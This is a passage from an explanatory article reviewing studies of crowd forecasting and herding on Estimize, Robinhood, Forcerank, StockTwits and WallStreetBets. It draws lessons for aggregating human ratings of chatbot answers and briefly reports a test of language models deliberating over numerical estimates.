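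### Influential users who were no more accurate

Some users affected the consensus much more than others. Da and Huang measured a user's influence by how many forecasts she had made, how often others had viewed them, how often later forecasts moved towards hers, and her PageRank score. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, gives a user a high score if many people view her forecasts, especially people who have high scores themselves.

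Users with high PageRank scores made more forecasts and attracted more views, but their forecasts were no more accurate on average. Being active and visible was apparently enough to gain influence. (A later passage in the article says influential users were more accurate, which contradicts this finding and the article's introduction.)

Other users nevertheless followed them. Looking at the page reduced the excess weight people gave their private information by 0.21 when few influential users had already made forecasts, and by 0.34 when many had (these are changes in the regression slope described above). The consensus later rose when influential users made early forecasts above it, and fell when they made early forecasts below it.

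Da and Huang then looked for cases in which the influential users were probably wrong. When an influential user forecast earnings above the consensus on a day the company's shares were doing badly, her optimism conflicted with whatever news was moving the price. The more forecasts of this kind there were, the less accurate the final consensus tended to be. Each one added only about 0.2 cents to the error, but an independent crowd would have diluted the mistake instead of repeating it. When the shares did badly and influential users forecast earnings below the consensus, the final consensus was slightly more accurate. On days when the shares did well, influential users' forecasts had no clear effect on accuracy.

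Da describes the extreme case in *Following the crowd*, a University of Notre Dame news article (Roddel, 2019). If everyone copies one influential user exactly, the consensus is just that user's forecast.

Copying may work better when people copy those with good records. Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát (2023), in *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online*, studied 27,624 loans on Prosper, an American website where many small lenders fund each loan together. Lenders could see the most recent contributions, so the researchers measured herding by how closely the size of each contribution followed those just before it. Herds led by lenders whose earlier loans had mostly been repaid tended to pick loans that did not default, though herding alone did not determine whether a loan turned out well. Successful lenders may simply choose better loans, so this doesn't prove that copying helped. But it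 suggests that the problem on Estimize was partly that forecasters' influence had so little to do with their accuracy.

### When seeing other people's estimates helps

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), the best-known experimental evidence against social influence, found less harm than its title implies. In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, estimated facts such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing.

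Seeing other answers greatly reduced diversity, but the groups' collective error did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly. By the identity above, the students must therefore have become more accurate individually. However, the answers clustered more tightly, the truth moved towards the edge of the cluster, and the students became more confident. An outsider seeking the group's advice would have been misled if they took its agreement as a sign of accuracy.

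Even the slight improvement may have been an artifact of how the researchers calculated averages. A few students guessed far too high. When students guessed how many assaults Switzerland registered in 2006, for example, the plain average of their first guesses was 135,051, but the true number was 9,272. Lorenz and colleagues therefore scored the groups by the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less influence and was 6,039 in this case. But they showed some students the plain average, which pulled low guesses up towards the truth.

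*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a larger experiment in which influence did help, which Becker first published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. Its 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some were in decentralised networks of 40 people, where everyone had the same number of connections. Others were in centralised networks, where one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. People in both kinds of network made an estimate, saw the average estimate of their connections, and revised twice. A control group revised without seeing others' estimates.

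In the decentralised networks, diversity (measured by the standard deviation) fell by 43%, yet the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%. The control groups' averages did not improve. The centralised networks showed no reliable change overall, because the effect depended on the central person's estimate. The error of the average fell by 43% when that estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

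The decentralised groups improved because people with worse estimates revised them more. Suppose the true number is 100, Ana guesses 110 and Ben guesses 160, so their average is 135. If each moves 30% of the way towards the other, the average stays at 135. But if Ana moves 10% of the way, to 115, and Ben moves 50%, to 135, the average falls to 125. Ana's estimate has more influence because she changes it less. Becker found this pattern even after allowing for the fact that people with worse estimates tend to be further from their neighbours' estimates. Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

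Becker's participants all made an independent estimate before seeing anyone else's, while most Estimize users could read the whole page before making a forecast. All later Estimize users could also see the early forecasts, which gave early forecasters an advantage that nobody had in Becker's decentralised networks. The Estimize pilot is closest to Becker's design, because people made a blind forecast and then revised it. Influence made almost no difference to the average error in the pilot, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

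Making an independent estimate first does not guarantee that seeing other people's estimates will help. The financial professionals whom Adjodah and colleagues studied also estimated independently first, and the predictions that relied more on other people's were still less accurate on average. But anyone collecting opinions, including a company that asks people to rate chatbot answers, can record each person's judgment before showing them the others, and later test whether the independent or the revised judgments produce a better aggregate.

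### A rule for predicting the effect

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) offers a simple rule for groups in which one person has much more influence than the rest. Let φ be the share of people whose first estimates are on the same side of the group's average as the truth. If the influential person is no more or less accurate than anyone else, φ is also the chance that she pulls the average toward the truth. Her influence should therefore usually help when φ is above one half and usually hurt when it is below.

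For example, suppose five people guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400, so the average is 100. If the truth is 50, four of the five guesses are on the same side of the average as the truth, and φ is 0.8. Giving one random person extra influence will probably move the average down, towards the truth. If the truth is 150, φ is 0.2, and the same change will probably move the average away from the truth. The rule assumes that the average moves only a little. If the group adopted the influential person's answer, its estimate could pass the truth and end up further away on the other side.

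Becker and colleagues use this to explain why experiments on discussion have produced conflicting results. In a conversation, a talkative or persuasive person can gain a lot of influence, so the result depends heavily on φ. When people only exchange numbers, influence is spread more evenly and the results vary less. Discussion can therefore do better than exchanging numbers on one question and worse on another.

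Nobody can calculate φ without knowing the truth, so Almaatouq and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the first estimates. They check whether those estimates fit a symmetrical bell curve or a distribution with a long tail of very high guesses. In their reanalysis, which included the data from both the Zurich experiment and Becker's, concentrated influence helped only when the distribution had a long tail. It tended to increase the error when the estimates fit a bell curve. Similar questions tend to produce similar distributions, so an organisation that regularly asks the same kind of question could learn which distribution to expect.

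This may be why herding did some harm on Estimize. Users could always see the Wall Street consensus, and the site excluded about 2.5% of forecasts as unreliable, so there were probably few wild guesses for influence to correct. But Da and Huang did not test this explanation.

Another approach is to have people discuss a question only in small groups and then average the groups' answers. Members influence one another, but the groups stay independent. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites experiments from 2018 and 2026 in which this method beat the average of a large crowd of independent people. It then reports a test of the method with three small language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which estimated the number of disks in photographs of a jar.

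Groups containing one of each model discussed their estimates until they agreed. The average squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.195 for the average of each group's first estimates and 0.164 for the answer the group agreed on. This is a real improvement, but the accuracy is still unimpressive, as the typical error fell only from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Showing the models one another's numbers without discussion also helped, but less. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion.

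## Robinhood: a sound overall portfolio and poor rushes into single stocks

Customers of Robinhood, a commission-free American share-trading app, invested money, whereas members of CAPS and Estimize only gave opinions. By mid-2020 Robinhood had about 13 million customers, half of them first-time investors, who held about three stocks each. From mid-2018 to August 2020, outsiders could download the number of accounts holding each stock, and the website Robintrack saved these counts about once an hour. Two studies of the counts seem to contradict each other. One found that the customers' overall portfolio did well, and the other found that the stocks they rushed into lost money.

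### The crowd's portfolio

Welch (2020), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, combined the counts into a single imaginary portfolio:

weight of a stock = number of accounts holding it / sum of these numbers over all stocks

In a portfolio built from holder counts, a stock with 200,000 holders gets twice the weight of one with 100,000, however many shares each person owns. Robintrack had no data on the amounts people held, so Welch tested the method on another broker's records from 1991 to 1996, which included them. The holder-count portfolio was almost the same as one that gave every household equal influence (their weights correlated at 0.97), but less similar to one that counted every dollar equally (0.78).

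Welch compared the Robinhood portfolio's returns with the four factors used for CAPS, plus two more for companies' profitability and how fast they invest. Over 27 months, the abnormal return was 1.29% a month, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 2.3% given the standard error. In the version published in 2022, Welch writes that the portfolio had "both good timing and good alpha".

The alpha depends heavily on the benchmark. Adjusting only for movements in the whole market lowers it to 0.61% a month, which is not distinguishable from zero. The six-factor alpha is higher partly because the portfolio leaned towards small companies, which did badly in those years, so the model's predicted return was lower. Nearly all the outperformance also came in one year. In the year to June 2019, the portfolio beat the safe interest rate by 8.2 percentage points and the market beat that rate by 8.0. In the following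 year, the portfolio beat it by 26.5 points and the market by 8.8.

Stocks with many holders were mostly heavily traded, and adjusting for this removes about half of the alpha. Welch also tracked a portfolio based only on trading volume from 1980 on. Its alpha was −0.32% a month after adjusting for the market alone and +0.16% with all six factors, so forty years of data don't settle whether such a portfolio is good.

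Welch's firmest conclusion is only that Robinhood customers as a group were not easy for professionals to exploit. That is compatible with the second research team's finding that the customers' overall performance was not reliably different from zero. It is also compatible with the CAPS result that the number of positive picks predicted almost nothing, though the positive alpha for widely held stocks may seem to conflict with that result.

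The record is still better than some of Robinhood investors' favourite stocks would suggest. In January 2019, Aurora Cannabis was briefly the most widely held stock on Robinhood, with 244,532 holders, about 7,000 more than Apple. At the end of that year, a company with 50 employees that sold building materials and cannabis products had about the same weight in Welch's imaginary portfolio as the bank J.P. Morgan, but that weight was only 0.59%. Most of the portfolio's money was in large, familiar companies, and the strange choices were too small to matter much.

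The "good timing" refers to growth in the total number of positions, from 4.3 million to 43.1 million, which continued as the market fell by a third in early 2020. Welch imagined an investor who moved money from cash into the market at the same pace. This investor would have gained 19.6%, less than the 28% from being fully invested throughout, but with less than half the daily variability. On average, only 35% of the money was in the market. Keeping a constant 35% invested would have earned about 10%, so the timing roughly doubled the return. However, much of the growth in positions came from new customers, and Welch calls the timing lucky.

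### The rushes

Barber, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, used the same counts to study sudden changes. Each day they took the stocks that had at least 100 holders the day before and had since gained more, and ranked them by the percentage increase in holders. The top 0.5% came to 4,884 cases, about nine a day. They call these "herding events", but "rush" is a safer word because the data show only that many people bought the same stock, not that they copied one another.

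In a typical rush, the number of holders rose by 56%, and the company was worth about $375 million. Its shares had usually just made a large move. The average return on the day was +14%, most of it from a jump at the market open, before customers could react. But about a third of the stocks had fallen sharply.

These stocks trailed the market by 3.5% over the next five trading days and by 4.7% over 20 days. Larger rushes came before larger losses. When the number of holders rose by at least 10%, the average abnormal return over 20 days was −1.8%. In the 45 cases where the number of holders rose by at least 750%, the average was −19.6%.

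Stocks often fall back after a jump, so Barber and colleagues checked whether this explained the losses that followed rushes. After they allowed for earlier returns, rushes still predicted a loss of 2.6% to 2.9% over five days. Stocks that people rushed into after a price fall also did badly, whereas an ordinary rebound would have raised their prices.

Barber and colleagues estimate that customers as a group lost about 4.3% on these rushes, or 5.5% relative to buying and selling the whole market at the same times, even though some customers bought early and sold at the top. They compared average purchase and sale prices from ten days before each rush to 20 days after it.

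### How both results can be true

Welch measured the holdings that Robinhood users had built up over time, while Barber and colleagues measured new purchases made during rushes. After a rush, an average of about 2,500 people held the shares. At nine rushes a day, the rushes of the past 20 trading days add up to about 440,000 positions, or 3% of the 15 million held on an average day. Losing 4.7% on 3% of a portfolio lowers its return by about 0.14 percentage points a month. Welch's 1.29% already includes losses of this kind.

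Welch also tried using holder counts that were three months old, and the alpha fell only to 1.20% a month, so the latest purchases weren't what made the portfolio do well. The losses after a rush, by contrast, were over within about a month.

The purchases in a rush are also less independent than those that make up the overall portfolio. People who hold Ford may have bought it in different years for different reasons, so some of their errors cancel. But those who buy a small drug company's stock on the morning it doubles are probably all responding to the same event, so their errors are much more correlated.

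Part of the loss is specific to markets, though. When thousands of people buy a small company's shares on the same day, they push up the price for one another. Barber and colleagues found no losses after rushes into companies worth more than $1 billion, whose prices amateurs can hardly move, which suggests that this buying pressure caused much of the loss. Preference data have no equivalent, since an answer doesn't get worse when more raters choose it. So we can't infer much from the size of the loss about how badly a crowd of raters could go wrong, but raters, like investors, can all notice the same thing at once.

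The evidence that rushes into single stocks did poorly is stronger than the evidence that the overall portfolio did well. It comes from thousands of separate events, and the losses appear both before and during the pandemic, though they were larger during it. The evidence on the overall portfolio comes from a single portfolio over 27 months that included a crash and an unusually fast recovery. Robinhood stopped releasing the counts in August 2020, so nobody can use them to check whether either pattern lasted.

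### What the app put in front of people

Robinhood customers concentrated their buying more than other amateurs did. On an average day, ten stocks received 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% among American retail investors in general. The app may have steered them towards the same few stocks, or it may have attracted people who would have bought those stocks anyway.

Barber and colleagues used three Robinhood outages in 2020 to see which trades came from its customers, who couldn't trade while customers of other brokers could. The table shows how many percentage points retail investors' share of all trades fell during the outages.

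| Outage | All stocks | 50 stocks most popular on Robinhood | 50 most attention-grabbing stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, all day | 0.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| March 3, morning | 1.7 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| June 18, late morning | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The attention-grabbing stocks are those with the highest predicted chance of a rush, based on signs such as large price moves, news and Google searches. During the March outage, retail trading fell much further in these stocks than in others, so Robinhood customers must have been unusually active in them. A general loss of interest among amateurs can't easily explain a drop that began and ended with the outage. Unusually heavy trading is an unlikely cause of the outage, because trading volume on March 2 was only the 12th highest of the surrounding 21 days.

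The June outage is less convincing, because the attention-grabbing stocks fell hardly more than the rest. The outages also can't show whether the app made its customers chase attention-grabbing stocks or merely attracted people who already did.

A list in the app helps to separate these explanations. "Top Movers" showed the 20 stocks whose prices had risen or fallen most that day. Most financial websites list winners and losers separately and display the winners more prominently. If the list affected what people bought, Robinhood customers should have bought big losers about as readily as big winners, and they did. Other amateurs bought far fewer of the losers. Still, Robinhood may simply have attracted more people who like to buy after a price falls.

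The best evidence comes from a rule that only companies worth more than $300 million could appear on the list. Barber and colleagues compared companies just above this limit that should have made the list with companies just below it whose prices had moved by similar amounts. Those above the limit gained about 96 more holders during the day than those below it. The same customers could buy shares in either group, so their tastes can't explain the difference, and neither can the price moves. A company worth $310 million also differs little from one worth $290 million, apart from its place on the list. When the researchers checked for a similar difference at $250 million, where the app had no limit, they found none.

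The size of the effect is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 49 to 247 extra holders depending on the range of company sizes and the type of curve the researchers fitted. The comparison shows that the list changed what people bought, but not that those purchases lost money. It also shows that a display can draw attention to a stock without telling customers that the stock is good or what others think of it. Anyone who collects ratings makes similar choices about display, including the order and formatting of the answers raters see.

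### Forcerank: a shared bias without herding

A crowd can be wrong in a consistent direction even when its members judge independently, with nobody steering them or showing them other people's opinions. Da, Huang and Jin (2020) studied such a crowd in *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section*.

Their data come from Forcerank, a website linked to Estimize. In each contest, users ranked ten stocks, usually from one industry, by how well they expected them to do over the next week. Users could not see one another's rankings, which prevented herding, and each user's list started in a different random order, so a shared starting order could not affect the result. Users earned points for accuracy, though cash prizes ended in June 2016. The study covers 1,045 users and 1,396 contests from February 2016 to December 2017.

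A user's favourite stock scored 10 and her least favourite scored 1. Da and colleagues averaged these scores for each stock and tested how well its recent returns explained the average:

score = λ₀ + λ₁(w₀R₀ + w₁R₁ + … + w₁₁R₁₁)

R₀ is the stock's return in the latest week, minus the average for the ten stocks in the contest. R₁ is the same figure for the week before, and so on for twelve weeks. The weights w add up to 1, and each is λ₂ times the one before it. λ₁ therefore measures how strongly users responded to past returns, and a higher λ₂ means they gave older returns more weight relative to recent ones.

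The estimates were 34.1 for λ₁ and 0.55 for λ₂, which gives the latest week 45% of the total weight. A stock that beat the contest average by 10 percentage points that week ranked about 1.5 places higher. A return from four weeks earlier counted 9% as much. When Da and colleagues let every week have its own weight, the latest week counted slightly more, but the weight on older weeks fell more slowly. Users also gave far more weight to losses than to gains, and more to returns in weeks when the company was in the news.

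Users relied on recent returns, but the stocks they collectively ranked highest earned less over the next week than the ones they ranked lowest. The lowest-ranked fifth gained an average of 0.155% a day, and the highest-ranked fifth gained 0.074%. After adjusting for risk, the gap was 0.07% a day, or about 18% a year, although the standard error is large enough that the true gap could be close to zero or twice as big.

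About a thousand users could not have moved the prices of these mostly very large companies. Da and colleagues think many other investors make the same mistake and push recent winners' prices too high. As evidence, they found a very similar pattern in the first purchases of short-term traders at an American broker in the 1990s. The consensus also predicted returns mainly for stocks in which professional institutions owned a smaller share.

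Recent returns can't fully explain users' errors, because they accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the consensus scores. The remaining variation also predicted returns in the wrong direction, so users seem to have shared another error that the researchers could not identify.

More users would not have solved the problem, because averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. Among the 35 most active users, only one clearly ranked recent winners lower, and the others did not rely less on past returns as they gained experience. Financial professionals also relied on past returns, though somewhat less, and they looked further back.

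The bias looked stronger in the second half of Da and colleagues' data. They suggest that a larger crowd may have made the consensus less noisy, and so made the bias easier to see. Their figures give this little support. With less noise, past returns should explain more of the variation in scores, but the share they explained fell slightly, from 7.4% to 6.9%.

A ranking that is reliably wrong can still be useful to people who know it is wrong, because they can reverse it. Da and colleagues did this by testing a strategy of buying the stocks that users ranked lowest. But they needed the stocks' later returns to discover the bias, and preference data usually don't include a record of outcomes.

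This crowd may have done worse than the one on CAPS because Forcerank covered a single week, while CAPS picks predicted returns over months. Another possible reason is that CAPS members chose which companies to give an opinion on, while Forcerank users had to rank all ten, including any they knew nothing about. They may have fallen back on whatever was easiest to see, such as last week's price change. If so, a rater who must choose between two answers on an unfamiliar subject could do something similar, and letting her skip the question might remove some of the bias. Neither study tested this, so it is only a plausible guess.

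## StockTwits and WallStreetBets: followers, attention and newcomers

On Forcerank, every user ranked the same ten stocks and every ranking counted equally. StockTwits, an American social network for investors with more than six million registered users, and WallStreetBets, a forum on the discussion website Reddit, are more open. People post as often as they like about whatever they like, and readers choose whom to follow. A researcher who wants a single answer from such a crowd has to decide whose posts to count and what to measure in them. A method that works one year may fail the next, after different people have joined.

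### Skilled posters had fewer followers

*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) studied 29,475 people who posted on StockTwits. It calls them "finfluencers", short for financial influencers, although the median poster had only ten followers. Software from the data company Bloomberg scored 72 million posts as positive, negative or neutral, and about three-quarters were neutral. For each poster, the researchers calculated the average abnormal return over the next 20 trading days from buying the stocks the poster praised and shorting the ones they criticised. Across posters, the median return was −0.37% and the average was −0.67%.

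One poster's result is weak evidence of her skill. The median standard error was 2.86 percentage points, so someone with no skill could easily score +3% or −3%. But luck can't explain all the differences between posters. If nobody had any skill, about 5% of posters would have had results that differed from zero at the 5% significance level, but 19.5% did.

To separate skill from luck, Kakhbod and colleagues fitted a mixture model, which treats the crowd as a blend of several types of people. It starts from

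measured return = true return + luck

Each poster's measured return is modeled as a true return plus luck. The true return is positive for skilled posters, zero for unskilled ones, and negative for "antiskilled" ones, whose readers would have done better by doing the opposite. Luck follows a bell curve whose width is the poster's own standard error, so any spread in measured returns beyond what luck would produce must come from true differences between posters. The researchers looked for the mix of poster types that made the 29,475 measured returns most probable. Their preferred version has two levels of skill and two of antiskill.

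| Type of poster | Average true abnormal return per month | Share of posters |
|---|---|---|
| Very skilled | +8.14% | 5.1% |
| Skilled | +1.49% | 23.5% |
| Unskilled | 0 | 16.6% |
| Antiskilled | −1.19% | 45.5% |
| Very antiskilled | −9.15% | 9.3% |

So nearly 29% of posters gave advice that was worth following, and nearly 55% gave advice that was worth reversing.

These figures estimate how many people in the crowd are skilled, but they don't identify them. Using the fitted model, we calculate that a poster whose advice has earned 3% a month, with the median standard error, has about a 43% chance of being skilled and a 37% chance of being antiskilled. Antiskilled posters are so common that many of them have good records by luck. Kakhbod and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of posters were unambiguously skilled.

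The estimated share of posters in each group is less certain than it looks. The model assumes that small amounts of antiskill are more common than large ones, and about a third of the milder antiskilled group would have a true return between zero and −0.5%, which is hard to tell from no skill. Some of the standard errors are also far too small. For a few posters, the measured return was thousands of standard errors away from zero, which no real skill could produce. Someone who praises the same stock every day for a week has made roughly one bet, not five, and unless the standard errors allow for that, the model will count some luck as skill and some bad luck as antiskill. The negative average return is a safer finding because it doesn't depend on the model.

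Kakhbod and colleagues then compared skill with popularity, using follower counts from February 2018, after the posts they had analysed were written. Posters with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. This goes further than the Estimize finding, which was only that influential users were no more accurate than the rest.

Skilled people also posted less. Someone with ten times as many posts was about 8 percentage points less likely to be skilled. (The paper's text gives 3.3 points, but the regression appears to use natural logarithms, in which case 3.3 points is the difference for 2.7 times as many posts.) The method may explain part of this pattern. The model has little data on people who rarely post, so it gives them roughly the average odds of being skilled, and it can identify someone as unskilled only after many posts. That wouldn't explain why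 frequent posters were also slightly more likely to be antiskilled.

A plain average of posts therefore gives the wrong people extra weight. The median person in the data had posted 52 times, and the most active tenth had each posted at least 289 times, so each of them counts at least five and a half times as much as the median person. Weighting by followers would be no better. Counting each person once would stop frequent posters from getting extra weight, but most of the people counted would still be ones whose advice was worse than useless.

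Kakhbod and colleagues argue that readers could have recognised skilled posters by their behaviour but mostly ignored the signs. The signs were faint, and a reader who used all of them would still have been guessing about any one person. Someone whose opinions were all positive was only about 3 percentage points less likely to be skilled than someone whose opinions were half positive. Posters who chased recent winners also tended to be less skilled. Those who criticised stocks that are hard to sell short tended to be slightly more skilled, which fits the evidence from CAPS that negative opinions are informative when few people can trade on them.

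Review by editors may make a platform's content more informative. Kakhbod and colleagues cite estimates that 56% of Seeking Alpha's authors and about 94% of professional analysts can predict returns, and conclude that more selective platforms have more informative content. But the studies behind those estimates used different statistical models, and people willing to write a long article for an editor to review may already have been better informed.

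Followers also prefer people who agree with them. J. Anthony Cookson, Joseph Engelberg and William Mullins studied 400,000 StockTwits users, some of whom had declared themselves bulls (who expect a price to rise) or bears (who expect it to fall). In Kakhbod and colleagues' summary, each group followed its own members and was therefore exposed mainly to views it already held. A bull who reads twenty optimistic posts in a morning may take them as twenty separate confirmations, even though she chose to follow the people who wrote them partly because they were optimistic. She is also less likely to see any private information the bears have.

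### Attention and sentiment predicted opposite returns

Posts contain at least two things that a researcher could measure. *Attention* is how much people post about a stock, and *sentiment* is how favourable the posts are. Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Signal*, calculated both for 1,500 companies, using posts on StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha from 2012 to 2021:

attention = posts about the company that day / all posts on the platform that day

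sentiment = average score of the posts about the company, from −1 to +1

Suppose 1,000 of the day's 100,000 posts are about Ford, and 600 of those score +1 and 400 score −1. Attention is 1% and sentiment is +0.2. If the number of Ford posts doubles tomorrow in the same proportions, and the platform's total stays the same, attention rises to 2% and sentiment stays at +0.2.

Users of the three platforms tended to discuss the same companies on the same days, but they had much less in common in what they thought of them. Cookson and colleagues measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several series that captures as much of their variation as possible. One such combination captured 67% of the variation in attention across the three platforms, but only 39% of the variation in sentiment. Three unrelated series would give 33%. If every pair of platforms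 correlates at ρ, the share is

(1 + 2ρ)/3

so 67% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.5 and 39% to one of about 0.08. News doesn't explain the overlap in attention, which hardly changed after the researchers controlled for press coverage and company announcements.

Different software had scored each platform's posts, which could make sentiment look less similar across platforms than it was. Cookson and colleagues therefore compared groups within StockTwits, such as professionals and novices, whose posts were all scored by the same software. The common part was 84% for attention but 28% for sentiment, where five unrelated groups would have given 20%, so the difference in software did not explain most of the disagreement in sentiment.

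Averaging opinions that correlate this weakly is useful if they contain some information, and sentiment did. When the part of sentiment common to the three platforms was one standard deviation higher, the stock's abnormal return the next day was 0.06 percentage points higher. When common attention was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was 0.13 percentage points lower.

Returns after favourable posts didn't reverse over the next 20 trading days, which suggests that the posts did more than set off a burst of buying. But in the third of cases with the most attention, prices rose about 4 percentage points more that day than in the third with the least, then fell back about 1.5 points in the following weeks. Amateurs were buying heavily on those days, much as Robinhood customers did when they rushed into single stocks. The overreaction was largest when there was no news about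 the company, while sentiment was informative only when there was news.

An extra return of 0.06% would rarely cover the cost of a trade. But sentiment and attention predict returns in opposite directions, which is another reason, besides the one from CAPS, not to rely on raw counts of approval. A count of favourable posts rises with both, so on StockTwits it mixes a useful signal with a misleading one.

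The pattern doesn't hold on every platform. Attention on Twitter or Seeking Alpha, taken alone, predicted almost nothing about the next day's returns. On WallStreetBets from 2018 to 2021, attention predicted higher returns and sentiment predicted nothing, so a researcher who generalized from StockTwits would have been wrong about both. StockTwits users talk mostly about small companies, whose prices amateurs can move more easily, which may explain some of the difference.

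### Longer posts were more informative

On May 8, 2019, StockTwits raised the maximum length of a post from 140 characters to 1,000. Cookson and colleagues compared the year before the change with the year after it to see whether the format of posts affected how useful the crowd's opinion was.

Before the change, a one-standard-deviation rise in StockTwits sentiment predicted a next-day return about 0.03 percentage points higher; afterward, it predicted a return about 0.10 points higher. The improvement was twice as large for stocks in the top quarter by post length. Sentiment on Twitter and Seeking Alpha, whose rules had stayed the same, did not become more predictive, so a general change in the market is an unlikely cause.

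Professionals probably accounted for much of the gain. They wrote longer posts than other users before the change, lengthened them more after it, and their sentiment predicted returns better than novices' did. The new limit may therefore have helped mainly because professionals had more to say than the old one allowed.

The improvement could also have arisen because the software interpreted longer posts more accurately. To test this, Cookson and colleagues used only posts that users had tagged as "bullish" or "bearish", which need no software to interpret. The improvement was about the same size, but with much less data it was no longer statistically significant. So the software explanation looks unlikely, though the test can't exclude it.

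The StockTwits aggregate became more informative when people could write more, even though the users, the topics and the way of computing the average stayed the same. A rater choosing between two chatbot answers can express far less than a 140-character post allows. The StockTwits data can't show whether asking the rater for a sentence of explanation would help in a similar way.

### Optimism about the whole market was a poor guide

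In a later paper, *Market Signals from Social Media*, Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined posts about individual companies into a daily measure of sentiment for the whole stock market. They removed the effects of company news and each company's usual level of sentiment, and gave larger companies more weight.

At this level, favourable sentiment typically came after five days of rising prices, and the rise then reversed almost completely over the next 20 trading days. High attention followed falling prices, which fell further the next day and did not recover. Sentiment was more favourable when the market had risen over the previous two days, so StockTwits users, like those on Forcerank, seem to have expected recent returns to continue. When the market dropped by at least 2% in a day, sentiment fell and attention rose, but neither changed much after a rise of the same size.

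The same posts predicted returns correctly for single companies and wrongly for the market. This may be because opinions mix two things. A person's view of Ford, for example, might combine something she has noticed about Ford with her general mood about stocks. The research on single companies compares companies on the same day, so a mood that affects all of them equally cancels out. Averaging across hundreds of companies instead cancels the separate observations and leaves the mood. If this explanation is right, sentiment about the whole market should be more alike across platforms than sentiment about single companies. The common part was indeed larger for the market, at 47% compared with 39% for single companies, although the two figures come from somewhat different calculations. The Seeking Alpha studies found a similar contrast between articles about single companies and general market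 commentary.

A crowd's good record on one kind of question therefore doesn't show that it will answer a broader question well, even when the broader answer is just an average of its narrower answers.

As on Forcerank, the crowd's opinions were still useful to someone who knew what usually followed them. Cookson and colleagues tested a strategy that estimated this relationship from past data each month and moved money in and out of the market accordingly. From 2013 to 2021, it earned about 4.6% a year more than the safe interest rate, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2.

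### WallStreetBets before and after GameStop

In January 2021, amateurs on WallStreetBets bought large numbers of shares in GameStop, a video-game retailer that many professional investors had sold short. As the price rose, short sellers had to buy shares back to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further in what traders call a short squeeze. The episode made the forum famous, and its membership grew from about 500,000 in July 2018 to 10.7 million in June 2021.

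In *Place Your Bets?*, Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues (2024) studied how the quality of research on WallStreetBets changed. They used "due diligence" reports, which contain some analysis and a clear recommendation to buy or sell. Moderators check reports before they carry that label. The sample has 5,050 reports from July 2018 to June 2021, according to Such Science's *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021*.

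Before the squeeze, the reports predicted returns. The investment firm Alpha Architect gives figures from an April 2023 draft, in which one additional buy report was associated with a 5.17% higher return over the next month. Without GameStop and the cinema chain AMC, the figure was 2.33%. A buy report in the five days before an earnings announcement was also associated with a 5.4-point higher chance that the company would beat analysts' forecasts. Reports predicted returns better when the people commenting on them agreed.

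After the squeeze, buy reports no longer predicted returns, and when analysts later revised their earnings forecasts, the revisions tended to go against the reports. Of the reports written after the squeeze, 95% recommended buying, compared with 88% across the whole period. The share of reports about strategies for pushing a price up, such as another short squeeze, rose by 165%, and the share about attention-grabbing stocks rose by 75%. Accuracy fell mainly in these two kinds of report, so more conventional analysis seems to have held up better.

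*Place your bets?* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the same study, concluded instead that both the people posting on WallStreetBets and the people using the site were skilled. The later version covers only about six months after the squeeze, so it can't show whether the forum recovered.

Even in the good years, the useful information may have been only in the checked reports. Alpha Architect also describes a study by Ryan Chacon, Thibaut Morillon and Ruixiang Wang, who used software to find 221,255 buy and sell recommendations in WallStreetBets posts from 2012 to early 2021. Following them earned no reliable abnormal return over any period from a day to a year, and the results were similar without the GameStop months. The 40 most frequent posters did no better, with a median abnormal return of −0.38% over two days. The two studies cover different years and use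 different methods, but the simplest explanation for their different results is that the useful information was in a small, labelled part of the forum and didn't show up when all the recommendations were pooled.

### Were the newcomers to blame?

WallStreetBets might have become less informative because new people arrived or because existing members started writing differently. Data from StockTwits, where researchers can see when each person joined, help distinguish these explanations. Cookson and colleagues compared the 11 months before January 2021 with the 11 months after.

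Before the squeeze, a one-standard-deviation rise in sentiment across the three platforms predicted a next-day return 0.11 percentage points higher, but afterwards it predicted essentially nothing. Cookson and colleagues then calculated StockTwits sentiment separately for users who had joined before 2020 and those who had joined since. The newer users' sentiment lost all its predictive value, while the established users' showed no detectable change. Newer users' monthly posts about short squeezes also rose from about 4,300 to more than 17,000, while established users' rose only from 8,040 to 8,180.

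This points to the newcomers, but not conclusively. In a direct test of whether newer users' sentiment had deteriorated more than established users', the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Newer users had been informative in 2020, so being new was not the whole problem. The bigger problem seems to have been that so many of them were looking for the next GameStop after January 2021.

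Newcomers who share a mistaken idea distort a crowd's ratings more than newcomers who simply know nothing. Suppose established users give a good stock an average score of +0.4 and a bad one −0.2. Newcomers who can't tell the two apart then join, write 90% of the posts, and give both stocks +0.5. The good stock now averages 0.49 and the bad one 0.43, so the gap has shrunk by nine-tenths but the order is still right. If newcomers instead give the bad stock +0.6 because it is a popular candidate for a short squeeze, its average rises to 0.52 and the crowd ranks it above the good one. The established users still know which stock is better, but nobody could tell that from the average alone.

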